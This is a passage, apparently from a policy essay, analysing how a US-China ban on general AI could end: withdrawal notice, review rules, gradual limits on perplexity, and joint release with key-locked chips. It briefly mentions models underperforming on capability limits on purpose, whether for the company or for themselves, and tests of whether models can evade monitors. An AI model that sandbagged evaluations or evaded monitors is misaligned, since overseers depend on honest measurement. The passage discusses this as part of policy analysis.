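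What players know about a game's length can also matter when one side's gain is the other's loss. *The Value of Two-Person Zero-Sum Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Neyman, 2012) studies long games of this kind in which each side has secrets. The payoff each side can secure may lie anywhere in a range, depending on what the two know about the length.

Once a state gives notice of withdrawal, which MIRI's draft sets at twelve months, the remaining months become a game with a known end. With the original payoffs, both sides then have reason to race immediately, so the ban would in effect end on the day of the notice. The earlier years need not unravel, because nobody knows when the notice will come. Scher and colleagues try to protect the last year as well by keeping a state that has left subject to "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.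 Finke suggests four months' notice instead of twelve, so that the members can respond in time if a country outside the agreement starts to build up its computing power. That would also shorten the period in which everyone knows the end date.

### Making the end uncertain on purpose

The governments could leave the date to chance, for example by holding a public draw each January with a one in ten chance of ending the ban. If each side contributed a sealed number and the sum decided the result, neither could control the draw. The chance of the ban ending would stay at 10 percent each year, everyone would agree on that figure, and there would be no secret end date to steal.

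But the result of a draw would not depend on whether general AI is safe to build. This draw would have a 27 percent chance of ending the ban within three years and a 12 percent chance of leaving it in force after twenty. If it ended the ban while alignment was still unsolved, both governments might want to sign a new one right away. If alignment had been solved for years, they would probably lift the ban without waiting for the draw. Both governments would know this, so they would not really expect the draw to determine when the ban ends.

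A draw might work better as a delay after judges have decided it is safe to proceed. The governments could hold one every month, so that the judges' decision would not reveal which month was the last. If detection takes a month and a lone racer earns 30 a year until caught, the highest tolerable chance of the ban ending is about 6.5 percent a month, so one in twenty would be low enough but one in twelve would not. At one in twenty, the average wait would be 20 months, and patients, companies and voters might reasonably ask why they had to wait that long for a technology the judges had declared safe.

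A secret panel could take safety into account and still keep the date hidden. If it chose the date far in advance, though, its members would have to keep the secret. If each of ten members had a 2 percent chance of leaking the date in any year, the chance of keeping it secret for five years would be only 36 percent. A panel that decided at the last moment would have less to leak, but governments could still try to learn how its members were leaning.

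Governments would also have to trust the panel. If it lifted the ban a month after an American company finished a large data center, China would suspect that someone had told the company, even if no one had. Finke wants the parties themselves to agree on the conditions for relaxing the limits, rather than leave the decision to a new organization, because they will differ in how much they fear AI. A secret panel with the power to decide would remove the protection of requiring their agreement. Governments that did not trust the panel could keep projects ready at all times, which would shorten the breakout time that inspectors rely on.

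An uncertain end date has some practical advantages. Finke points out that a fixed expiry date gives interest groups a moment to organize their lobbying around. Doubt about the end can also discourage preparation, as it did at the Pentagon in 1959. But it also makes useful work harder to plan. If a ban has a 10 percent chance of ending each year, a safety project that needs five years has only a 59 percent chance of finishing before the ban ends. Researchers might choose shorter projects and leave the hardest problems alone.

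The end date might stay uncertain without any special mechanism if the condition for lifting the ban were hard to forecast. The 2025 statement requires broad scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe, and nobody can say in which year that will happen. Unlike a random draw of the end date, this condition is also at least related to the danger.

But the research needed to meet the condition also makes the end date easier to forecast. If scientists publish their results, every government can see the remaining problems being solved and the hazard rising. Roussel and colleagues also find that states have more reason to pause while they are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence, and research may remove that doubt too.

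Keeping safety research secret would hide that the ban was about to end, but would probably do more harm than good. It would slow the research, and a government that solved the last problem alone would know before its rival that the ban was about to become unnecessary. Salmi suggests that organizations facing a breakup should tell people privately instead of announcing it, because cooperation can last while people are unsure what the others know. If governments followed the same advice during a ban on general AI, each side would be more likely to imagine what the other was hiding.

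The objection assumes that progress is steady enough to forecast. Alignment might depend on one insight that could come next month or in thirty years. If so, publishing everything would reveal little about the end date. The two governments' forecasts would also differ, and Neyman's result suggests that even small differences can matter. But the governments can't count on this disagreement to last, since both would be reading the same papers and asking the same experts.

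Predictable progress does not always undermine restraint. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, safety advances at a constant rate that both firms know. The firms can keep development level with safety indefinitely by threatening to race forever after any violation. With more general profit functions and a limit on the risk of disaster, this works exactly when each firm would always rather keep level than have both race. The firms know how much development will be safe on any future date, but the restraint never ends, so they always have something left to lose. A ban that freezes capability and then lifts all at once lacks this advantage.

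## Review, renewal and lifting in steps

The members of a ban can agree to meet after some years and decide whether to continue it, instead of fixing an end date or leaving the end to chance. The treaty then has to specify what happens if they can't agree.

### Who holds the veto

Under an expiry rule, the ban ends unless every member agrees to extend it, so any member that wants to resume development can end the ban by refusing. Under a continuation rule, the ban stays in force unless every member agrees to lift it, so any member that wants to keep it can do so. Suppose that each member is 80 percent likely to want the ban to continue, whatever the others want:

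| | Expiry rule | Continuation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who can decide alone | A member that wants to resume | A member that wants to keep the ban |
| Chance that a ban with two members survives a review | 64 percent | 96 percent |
| Chance that a ban with five members survives a review | 33 percent | Over 99.9 percent |

The real gap would be smaller, because governments that read the same evidence tend to change their minds together. Adding members widens the gap, since each new member can veto changes. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say over changes to their draft treaty, so that the members can adapt it quickly.

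How much the rule matters depends on what a power could gain by racing alone, as it did for a ban that could end only at a change of government. With the original payoffs and a review every five years, two powers can comply even if each review has an 80 percent chance of ending the ban, so either rule would work. If racing alone is worth 30, they can comply only if that chance is at most about 8 percent. In the example, the chance is 36 percent under the expiry rule and 4 percent under the continuation rule, so only the continuation rule would work.

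The choice of rule also affects how governments prepare. Under an expiry rule, even a government that wants to keep the ban has to prepare for its end, because the ban lapses if its rival does nothing. Under a continuation rule, a government that is behind can refuse to lift the ban until it has caught up. Its rival then gains less from stockpiling chips, and may even lose if the stockpile makes the government that is behind less willing to lift the ban.

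All this assumes that a government that loses the vote stays in the treaty. If withdrawing is as easy as refusing an extension, the two-member ban's chance of surviving falls back to 64 percent whatever the rule. But leaving openly is usually harder than letting a treaty lapse, because the government has to explain itself and take the blame. Many treaties let a state leave only if it cites extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had no end date.

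Drafters could leave out the right to withdraw. Finke points out that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal generally doesn't allow it, although the parties can always end the treaty by unanimous consent. A state can still appeal to a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. Finke finds it hard to predict what would count, but says one likely case is a country outside the agreement getting a realistic chance to overtake the members. It is unclear how much these rules would restrain a great power, since Finke assumes that the main penalty for breaking the agreement is damage to a state's reputation.

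### Finke's timetable

Finke recommends a five-year agreement between the NATO countries and China. During that time, the members set up an organization that proposes conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the members accept them, the limits stay until the conditions are met. If they can't agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member can withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

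The model for this is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members weren't yet sure what measures to take and committed to research first. That convention did not limit emissions, but Finke wants the limits on AI in force from the start, because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thins. Finke would postpone only setting the conditions for lifting them. The first five years would also show how the limits affect safety research, which should help the organization write better conditions.

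Extending the agreement takes consent, so it appears to expire by default. Finke warns that under a fixed time limit, developers who expect no renewal will use the remaining time to prepare, so the same warning applies to year five of this plan. A government that would rather resume only has to object to every condition the organization proposes.

Whether the plan unravels depends on how likely the members think they are to agree on a set of conditions. Suppose that if they do, the ban continues with a 10 percent chance of ending each year, and that otherwise both sides race from year six. With the original payoffs, complying in year five is worthwhile if the chance of agreement is at least 15 percent. If racing alone is worth 10, the chance has to be at least 53 percent. If racing alone is worth 30, complying isn't worthwhile even when agreement is certain.

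The two-year extension helps if the members are close to a deal and need more time. Otherwise it only moves the ban's known final year from the fifth to the seventh, and in the strict theory both sides would start racing as soon as they signed it.

Finke also suggests letting a subset of the members approve the conditions if unanimity looks too unlikely. That would stop a small member from blocking them, but any subset worth having would include both the United States and China, the two members most likely to disagree.

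### How much notice to give

Finke chose a notice period of four months, the time the fastest data center buildout so far took, so that members would be free to resume before an outside country that already has the chips could finish building a data center. Finke compares this with 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analyzed in 2010, roughly seven in ten of which had longer notice periods (four months is at the 28th percentile). Among arms treaties, New START and the Biological Weapons Convention required three months, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires twelve.

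A short notice period protects members against outsiders but exposes them to each other. Suppose a departing state already has a data center full of chips that it has been using lawfully, and its rivals start building theirs the day it gives notice. If they need 12 months and the notice period is four months, the departing state can start training eight months before they can. A 12-month notice period would remove this head start, provided the departing state waits until the period ends before it starts training.

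A country that gives notice of withdrawal may not wait for the notice period to end. If it starts a forbidden training run on the day it gives notice, it is 12 months ahead whatever the treaty requires. Inspectors might find out within weeks, but governments with unfinished data centers couldn't respond by starting their own runs. They would have to stop the violator another way, such as cutting off its supply of chips or, in the extreme, attacking the site. In working out the violator's lead, the detection lag therefore has to be counted as at least the time the other governments need to get ready.

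MIRI's twelve months and Finke's four address different dangers. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, and cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which no member could leave for roughly its first 14 years.

### Bargaining before a renewal

A government can benefit from preparing for the end of a ban even when everyone expects its renewal, because preparation improves its bargaining position. Suppose renewing the ban is worth 10 in total to two powers, and they bargain over how to divide this, for instance through trade concessions or the location of inspectors. Each gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of whatever the deal adds. If both would get nothing without a deal, they get 5 each.

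Now suppose A spends 1 on chips and power stations, which would make A 1.5 better off in a race and B 1.5 worse off. A will now reject any deal that gives it less than 1.5, and B will accept anything better than −1.5. They split the remaining 10 equally, so A gets 6.5 and B gets 3.5. After subtracting the 1 it spent, A has gained 0.5, even though nobody raced. B has the same incentive to prepare, and if both do, the effects cancel out and each ends up with 4.

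The economist Bård Harstad found a related problem in climate agreements. A country that has invested in green technology can cut its emissions cheaply, so at the next round of talks the others will want it to cut more. In *Climate Contracts* (2012), Harstad showed that countries that foresee this invest too little when an agreement is short or close to its end. *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements* (2016) adds that short agreements can leave every country worse off than having no agreement.

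Under a ban on general AI, inspection methods are probably the closest counterpart to green technology. A government that invents a cheap way to monitor chips may have to accept more monitoring itself, so it has less reason to invent one shortly before a review. Data centers, by contrast, improve a government's position if the talks fail, so governments will tend to build too many of them.

Harstad's solution is to make an agreement stricter towards its end and to renegotiate it before it expires. Both measures look sensible for a ban, although the reasoning doesn't carry over exactly, since the stricter limits in Harstad's model are meant to encourage investment. Tighter limits on new data centers in the last two years would restrict preparation when it is most tempting. If the members negotiated in year three and failed to agree, the existing ban would still have two years to run, and a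 stockpile would be a less immediate threat.

In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), the political scientist Koremenos argues that states prefer finite terms, despite these problems, when they can't tell how an agreement will divide the gains. A finite term lets them see how the agreement works and then renegotiate. Renegotiating takes effort, which is a reason not to make the term too short. Koremenos applies the argument to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to last indefinitely, while countries such as Italy and West Germany did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever without knowing what they would lose by it.

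Governments would know little about the effects of a ban on general AI. China might refuse to sign a permanent ban that could keep it in second place but accept a five-year one. An end date may therefore be necessary to get a ban started, even though it makes the last years harder to sustain.

### Raising the limit gradually

The members can lift a ban gradually instead of keeping it or lifting it all at once. Finke envisions a series of increases in the computing power that developers may use for training. The agreement would in effect end once the limit was too high to matter.

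A head start is worth less when the limit rises in steps. If the ban lifts completely and A is six months ahead, A can keep going and may extend its lead. If the limit rises tenfold instead, A reaches the new limit first but has to stop there, and B catches up six months later. If the next increase comes after two years, the two are level for the remaining 18 months. Preparation then gives A a modest advantage for six months, and observers can test the stronger systems before anyone goes further. Fudenberg and Koh's result about firms that keep pace with safety also favors steps, because each side gets some of the benefits while it waits.

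Lifting the ban in steps does less to prevent open or secret violations. A government that breaks one limit can also pass the next, going as far as its chips and methods allow before the others respond. The threat of losing the later steps is what deters it, so there must still be later steps that it values.

In *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (2002), Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas model two players who repeatedly choose how much to cooperate and can never go below their previous level, as when countries scrap weapons for good. A player who has been cheated can only respond by refusing to add more. Both therefore start with a little and add to it gradually, because a large first step would give the other side too much to gain by stopping there. If payoffs change smoothly with the level of cooperation, the players never reach the level that would be best for both, however patient they are.

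Lifting a ban has a similar problem, since nobody can make a rival forget how to build a system it has already built. For illustration, suppose that a step of size $s$ is worth $s$ to each side if both keep to the schedule. A side that breaks the schedule gains an extra $4s$ but loses all the later steps. If each step is a fraction $r$ of the one before, and each side gives the next step a weight of 0.95, they keep to the schedule as long as

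$$\frac{0.95\,r}{1-0.95\,r} \;\ge\; 4, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r \ge 0.84.$$

At $r = 0.84$, the first step covers 16 percent of the way to unrestricted development, and 18 percent remains after ten steps. Each step is smaller than the one before, and there is no last step. If the members announced that the tenth step would be the last, a side that broke the limit during that step would lose nothing later, so both sides would break it. Neither would then have anything to lose by breaking the limit at step nine, and by backward induction the same would be true of every earlier step.

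A gradual schedule does make the last step less dangerous than lifting the ban all at once. In this example, the temptation at step ten is about a fifth of what it was at step one, and governments might ignore a gain that small, as Radner's firms do. They could also replace the final limit with permanent rules that all of them value, such as shared inspections, so that a violator would still have something to lose.

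But equal steps in computing power may not bring equal steps in capability, and a late step that looks small might produce general AI. A fixed limit on computing power also loosens as data and algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, leaving the limit alone would have the same effect as raising it tenfold every 25 months, or 243-fold over Finke's five years. To keep capability from rising, the members would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research, as MIRI's draft does.

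### OpenAI's evolving limits

OpenAI has proposed limits that would track capability more directly. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came $i$-th in a text of $N$ tokens, its pretraining loss is

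$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,$$

and its perplexity is $e$ raised to that number. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower is better.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies commit not to go beyond a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the present practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone. According to the passage quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, more transformative capabilities are expected to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but Pachocki does not know what they will be.

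Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their two principles were that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Downes (2026), who quotes both principles in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

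That is harsh, but a limit that can always rise is indeed not a permanent ceiling. This helps prevent unraveling, because the proposal has no end date and no announced last step. Each limit stays in place until developers meet the condition for raising it, which is in principle a continuation rule.

So far, there is little to enforce the rule. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. There is also no notice period for withdrawing. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a commitment that labs could adopt individually, so each could also abandon it on its own at any time.

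Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan also argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, and that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. Reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own.

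OpenAI's older models illustrate the first objection. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length. The two had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of general capability and o3 scored 149. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

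Companies under a limit also have a reason to make their models look worse at prediction than they are. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but may still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that, but subtler tricks could be hard to tell from ordinary design choices. Even honest companies' figures are difficult to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. OpenAI employees replied that it would be easy to adjust for this.

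Faisal reports that Kaplan's alternative combines a score for the finished model, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies. This would cover far more of what matters, but a limit on scores has the same weakness, because a company that wants to stay below the limit gains when its model scores badly, and so does a model acting in the company's interest or its own.

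It is uncertain how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points per year of release date, while the best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The history of OpenAI's models suggests that the limit could slow progress even less for a while. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so a limit just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved in that time.

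The half of progress that the limit stops may come back later. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies would spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues expect the same, and think a company that broke the standard, or waited for someone to relax it, could quickly return close to the original trend. By Ivanov's figures, two years under a limit would leave open models about 13 points lower than they would otherwise have been, and a developer that had kept improving its methods could recover part of that gap within one training run. Every company would know this about its rivals, so each would have reason to keep its next model ready. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, partly because the limits might rise only gradually, or never rise far enough for companies to use all the improvements they had saved up. They would support it much more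 if it also restricted research on better pretraining methods.

Choosing the size of each step would also be difficult. No model can predict text perfectly, so loss has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. As models approach the floor, the steps in loss have to shrink, as in the example above, but the gains in capability may not shrink with them. If the transformative capabilities that Pachocki expects arrive between 0.70 and 0.68, that 0.02 reduction in loss could be worth more to the first company to achieve it than all the earlier steps together.

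## Joint development and simultaneous release

Lifting a ban in steps shortens the head start of a government that begins developing general AI early. Joint release is meant to remove that head start by giving every party general AI at the same time. A government that starts early then stays ahead only until the joint release.

In the earlier model with a three-month detection lag, a secret start brought a gain of 6 and an expected loss of 2.62. If joint release cancels 60 percent of the value of the lead, the gain falls to 2.4, which is less than the expected loss, so neither side starts early. With a one-year lag, joint release would have to cancel about 80 percent to prevent an early start.

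Joint development and simultaneous release work only if the system everyone receives is at least as good as anything a violator has built in secret. If the joint project pauses during the ban, a secret one can overtake it. So either the joint project continues while everyone else stops, or all the parties stop and later start again from the same point.

### One project while national ones stay banned

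The United States proposed this idea for atomic energy in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Under its Baruch Plan, an international authority would control all dangerous atomic work. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and no country could veto punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

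In 2023, Jason Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Scher and colleagues cite this and a 2024 proposal by Miles Brundage as plans for avoiding a race. They don't think such a project is acceptable yet, because nobody, including an international body, knows how to align advanced AI. In their draft treaty, a globally monitored project is instead one of the possible conditions for lifting the ban.

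Finke sees removing competition as the main benefit. Companies that say they would like to slow down but fear being overtaken could work in one project and spend more on safety, while the limits still applied to everyone outside it. The project would still have to decide when it was safe to go further. It could also become powerful compared with any one member, so Finke doubts that many governments would work to create it.

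*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a leading American company with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI with DeepSeek. Both governments would channel their AI investment into the joint lab, which would have the best researchers and the most computing power. Goldstein and Salib want it to be the best lab in the world because a promise to share models is not credible on its own. A country could build a better model in secret and hand over an inferior one. Their proposal doesn't include a ban on other labs, but a ban would make it easier for the joint lab to stay ahead.

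Another model is Intelsat, the international organization that built and owned the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a project with a monopoly on developing general AI, designed to keep the leading country from using it to become a dictatorship. The founding members would be a small group of democracies, and the United States would have 52 percent of the votes. The United States would also run the project from day to day, and other countries would influence only a few decisions. Forethought argues that this should make the plan easier for the United States to accept. But US control also makes the plan a poor fit for a ban that depends on China. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat for most of its history and set up a rival organization in 1971.

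Members of any joint project also learn how to build general AI, and they keep that knowledge if they leave. Suppose a country working alone would need 24 months of research and 12 months to build a data center, and could do both at once. It would be 24 months from general AI. If it learns enough from the project that only three months of research remain, the data center becomes the bottleneck and the time falls to 12 months. A country that already has a suitable data center could finish in three.

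Control over chips therefore matters more after a joint project begins than before. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the parties dismantled existing AI chips and the factories that supply them. They propose leaving the chips in place under inspection so people can keep using today's AI. A joint project needs many chips of its own, and the country that hosts them could seize them.

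### Separate projects that share their results

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would continue to train their own models in data centers that both the United States and China could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, explains that the two countries would raise the limit on capabilities at the same time and rate, and that everyone in the world could use the resulting AI.

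The projects would also share nearly all their research. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by an employee of the AI evaluator METR, describes how this could work. Anyone could read the same training code and designs as a company's researchers, and run the same experiments. The models would stay locked up, even from the researchers. Outsiders could then check whether a company was following a rule without sending it a questionnaire and waiting for its lawyers to approve the answers.

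Two countries that share their research can still finish at different times if one has more chips. If they use the same methods and start on the same date, but one has half as many chips, its training run will take about twelve months when the other country's takes six. The better-equipped country would then have a six-month lead. To finish together, they would have to share chips too, or limit both sides to the number that the country with fewer chips has.

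Shared knowledge also helps anyone who wants to cheat. In the comments on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader suggested placing Chinese officials and researchers in American labs, and American ones in Chinese labs, while keeping the research from the public. Another replied that if someone discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know of it and each could use it in secret. The deal would then hold only if each government feared misalignment enough to refrain even while suspecting the other of cheating. Publishing the research has the same weakness, with many more potential violators.

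One critic of pauses goes further and suggests that the United States open its AI industry to Chinese firms, so that the two countries reach superintelligence together. The critic offers this idea tentatively and concedes that it may be a bad one. Joint development would reduce the advantage of being first but not the risk of losing control, and the work might go faster because neither side would repeat the other's failures. Each government could also keep its best researchers on a separate project at home.

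### Why a leader might keep sharing

Game theorists have studied whether the leader in a technology race would share knowledge voluntarily. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modeled a race in which progress depends partly on luck and new technologies can harm both sides. The leader can share some of its discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue the technology itself. Stafford and Trager compare this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers countries help with civilian nuclear power in return for agreeing not to build nuclear weapons.

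They argue that sharing knowledge with the laggard is a better way to keep it from racing than paying it. For example, suppose the laggard is six months behind, and its threat to resume racing is serious only while the gap is under a year. If the leader pays it to stop and continues its own work, the gap grows to 18 months within a year, and the leader no longer has a reason to pay. The laggard can foresee this, so it won't accept the deal. If the leader shares its results instead, the gap stays at six months and the threat remains serious.

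The effect of the gap between the leader and a laggard depends partly on how much minor advances are worth. If they are worth little, the leader can persuade a laggard that is far enough behind to stay out of the race. If they are valuable and being first to the major advance matters a great deal, only a laggard that is close behind can compel the leader to share. AI looks more like the second case, since current models already earn large sums.

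Stafford and Trager find that such deals can work even without perfect monitoring. One reason they give is that a leader can probably hide a discovery only by keeping it out of products, so the leader gains less from the discovery. This reason is less convincing for AI that speeds up AI research, because a company can use an unreleased model for research without selling anything.

### Equal access to a finished system

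The parties could also share only the final product. Goldstein and Salib point out that a model is computer code, so the leader can give away a copy without losing its own, which was not possible with battleships or nuclear warheads. But a copy is of limited use without enough chips to run it. A country with 10,000 times less computing power than its rival could run only one copy for every 10,000 its rival ran. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the two countries to divide the computing power for running models roughly equally.

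Even an equal division might not last. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of AI-driven growth of 150 percent a year in the United States and 100 percent in China. If the two economies started equal, the American one would be about nine times the size of the Chinese one after ten years. Plan A addresses this by confining AI-driven growth to special zones that all the parties monitor. Simultaneous release would thus need rules that continue long after the release, and a government that expected its economy to grow faster would have a reason to abandon them.

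### Chips that need every party's consent

A country that leaves a joint project can't rush ahead on its own if its chips stop working. Three papers from 2025 set out a design for such chips, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how the owner uses the chip. The second processor could prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing anything else about the run, or could block runs above the limit. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that this is useful because there may be no organization that every country would trust to inspect its AI program closely.

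For joint release, the chips could block large training runs until every party had supplied a digital key. Finke mentions agreements in which members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, but assumes in the recommendations that no such system exists. The chip designs are not ready, and early versions may have weaker security and enforce only simple rules. Countries would also have to trust the chips, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers both a jointly developed design and redundant designs. Older chips without the enclosure would need separate controls.

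Hidden chips would escape the system. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with the remaining 1.5 percent. This estimate assumes that a covert project has to develop its own AI. If the project stole a copy of the joint system, it could skip most of that work, so the models need at least as much protection as the chips.

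If a party can switch off all of its rival's chips by withholding a key, it can threaten hospitals, banks and power grids that depend on AI. The parties could reduce this danger by requiring keys only for large training runs and letting existing models continue without them. They would still need a rule for what happens when someone withholds a key. Keeping the chips locked would let one government stop everyone else from using them, but unlocking them after a waiting period would let a government that wants to race do so once the period ends.

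### Whether the leader would give up its lead

A ban that freezes the present ranking would keep China in second place, and Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept that permanently. Joint release offers it a way out of second place. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that Plan A's enforced tie would be an improvement for China, because China is losing the race.

China's public position in late 2026 was not encouraging. In September, *China Fires Back at AI Slowdown Proposal Ahead of Trump-Xi Meeting* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that China had rejected the American AI leaders' calls to slow down. In December, Chinese researchers were also opposing a slowdown and asking for targeted safeguards instead, according to *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (International Business Times, 2026). Neither position rules out joint development, which would at least let Chinese AI continue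 to advance.

The United States would have to give up more. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of the treaty they propose, and Planned Obsolescence expects total research transparency to eliminate much of it. Goldstein and Salib argue for accepting this because the leader isn't safe either. It might still lose the race, which could mean annihilation in a war, and a rival that was falling behind might attack while it still could.

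The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give a rough idea of when a leader would prefer a tie. The calculation is inferred from their model and is not one of their results. It again assumes a leader with an 88 percent chance of winning and a loss of control that is five times as bad as a safe win is good. If the alternative is an open race with a risk $r$ of catastrophe, the leader can expect

$$0.88(1-r) - 5r.$$

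If joint release gives each side half the value of winning, the leader prefers it when the risk is above 6.5 percent. Because both sides can use the same software, joint release might be worth 80 percent of a win to each. The leader would then prefer it at any risk above 1.4 percent. But a leader that expects its rival to keep the ban anyway has an expected payoff of 0.88, so it has no reason to share. It will want to share only once it believes the ban would otherwise collapse.

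This suggests that the parties should sign the agreement to share at the start of the ban, when both are still afraid. If they wait until alignment is nearly solved, the leader may prefer to risk a race.

Salib proposes that the United States use the threat of throttling China to get a mutual deal, and give up the throttling in exchange for pacing. In Stafford and Trager's model, though, a laggard gets the leader to share by staying close behind when the stakes are high. If throttling succeeded, China would fall further back and the United States would have less reason to keep its side of the deal. China might therefore ask for shared research or chips before it agreed to stop anything. The Soviet Union had a similar objection to the Baruch Plan, under which the United States would have given up its bombs last.

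Fudenberg and Koh find that a leader may let its rival catch up even without a deal. In their equilibrium with restraint, the firm that is behind develops at full speed while the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety until its rival catches up. The two then advance together. The leader accepts this because the danger depends only on the most advanced system, so a follower adds no danger while it catches up. This equilibrium requires a high enough risk of disaster and a leader that can see how advanced its rival's system is.

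### Being level and sharing the prize

Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to cut corners and rush is greatest when two states are evenly matched. This seems to be a drawback of making them equal, but their thresholds also show a benefit. Suppose that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, that the loser gets nothing, and that losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good. Two equal powers can then keep a ban that a follower would break, but they can also get stuck in a race when a clear leader would rather hold back. Parity therefore helps two governments if they can inspect each other and expect each other to comply, but it can hurt them otherwise.

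Joint release changes the size of the prize as well as the distance between the racers. The table below shows what share of the winner's payoff the loser must get for a power to keep pausing while its rival does. As in the earlier calculation, the harm from losing control is 5 and racing alone always gives the same speed advantage.

| Risk of racing | Equal powers | A clear follower |
|---|---|---|
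| 5 percent | 23 percent | 56 percent |
| 2 percent | 69 percent | 82 percent |
| 1 percent | 85 percent | 91 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 92 percent | 96 percent |

While racing is still dangerous, a promise to share even part of the gains is enough to keep two equal powers in the ban. As alignment research makes racing safer, they have to promise to share nearly all the gains. Both must also believe that the promise will hold after one of them breaks the ban, but a government that wins by cheating is unlikely to share what it has won. Joint release therefore still depends on inspectors and chip controls to keep a cheater from winning outright.

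### Who could block the release

Finke warns that if the ban cannot end until a particular state joins the joint project, that state can keep the ban in force by staying out. Any member whose vote or key is required can do the same by withholding it. Suppose five countries each hold a key, and each has a 5 percent chance of withholding it in a given year for reasons unrelated to safety. If release requires all five keys, the chance that at least one country blocks it that year is 23 percent. If four keys are enough, the chance of a blocked release falls to about 2 percent, but then the other members can outvote the United States or China, which neither is likely to accept.

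Because joint release gives everyone the same system, a government that is behind has less reason to block it until it catches up. A government may still object because general AI would threaten its hold on power or wipe out its main industries, or because it thinks the system is unsafe. The other members may be unable to tell which of these is its real reason.

Letting the ban lapse after two years of deadlock would prevent an endless veto, but it would also bring back a known end date. The members could instead agree that, after a deadlock, the joint project continues under its existing limits and national projects stay banned. Blocking would then delay the release without giving anyone a chance to start first.

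### What inspectors would have to check on release day

Simultaneous release works only to the extent that the parties are confident it is simultaneous and equal. They would need to check at least five things.

| What the parties need to know | Possible check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone received the same system | Compare digital fingerprints of the files | Identical copies may share a hidden flaw |
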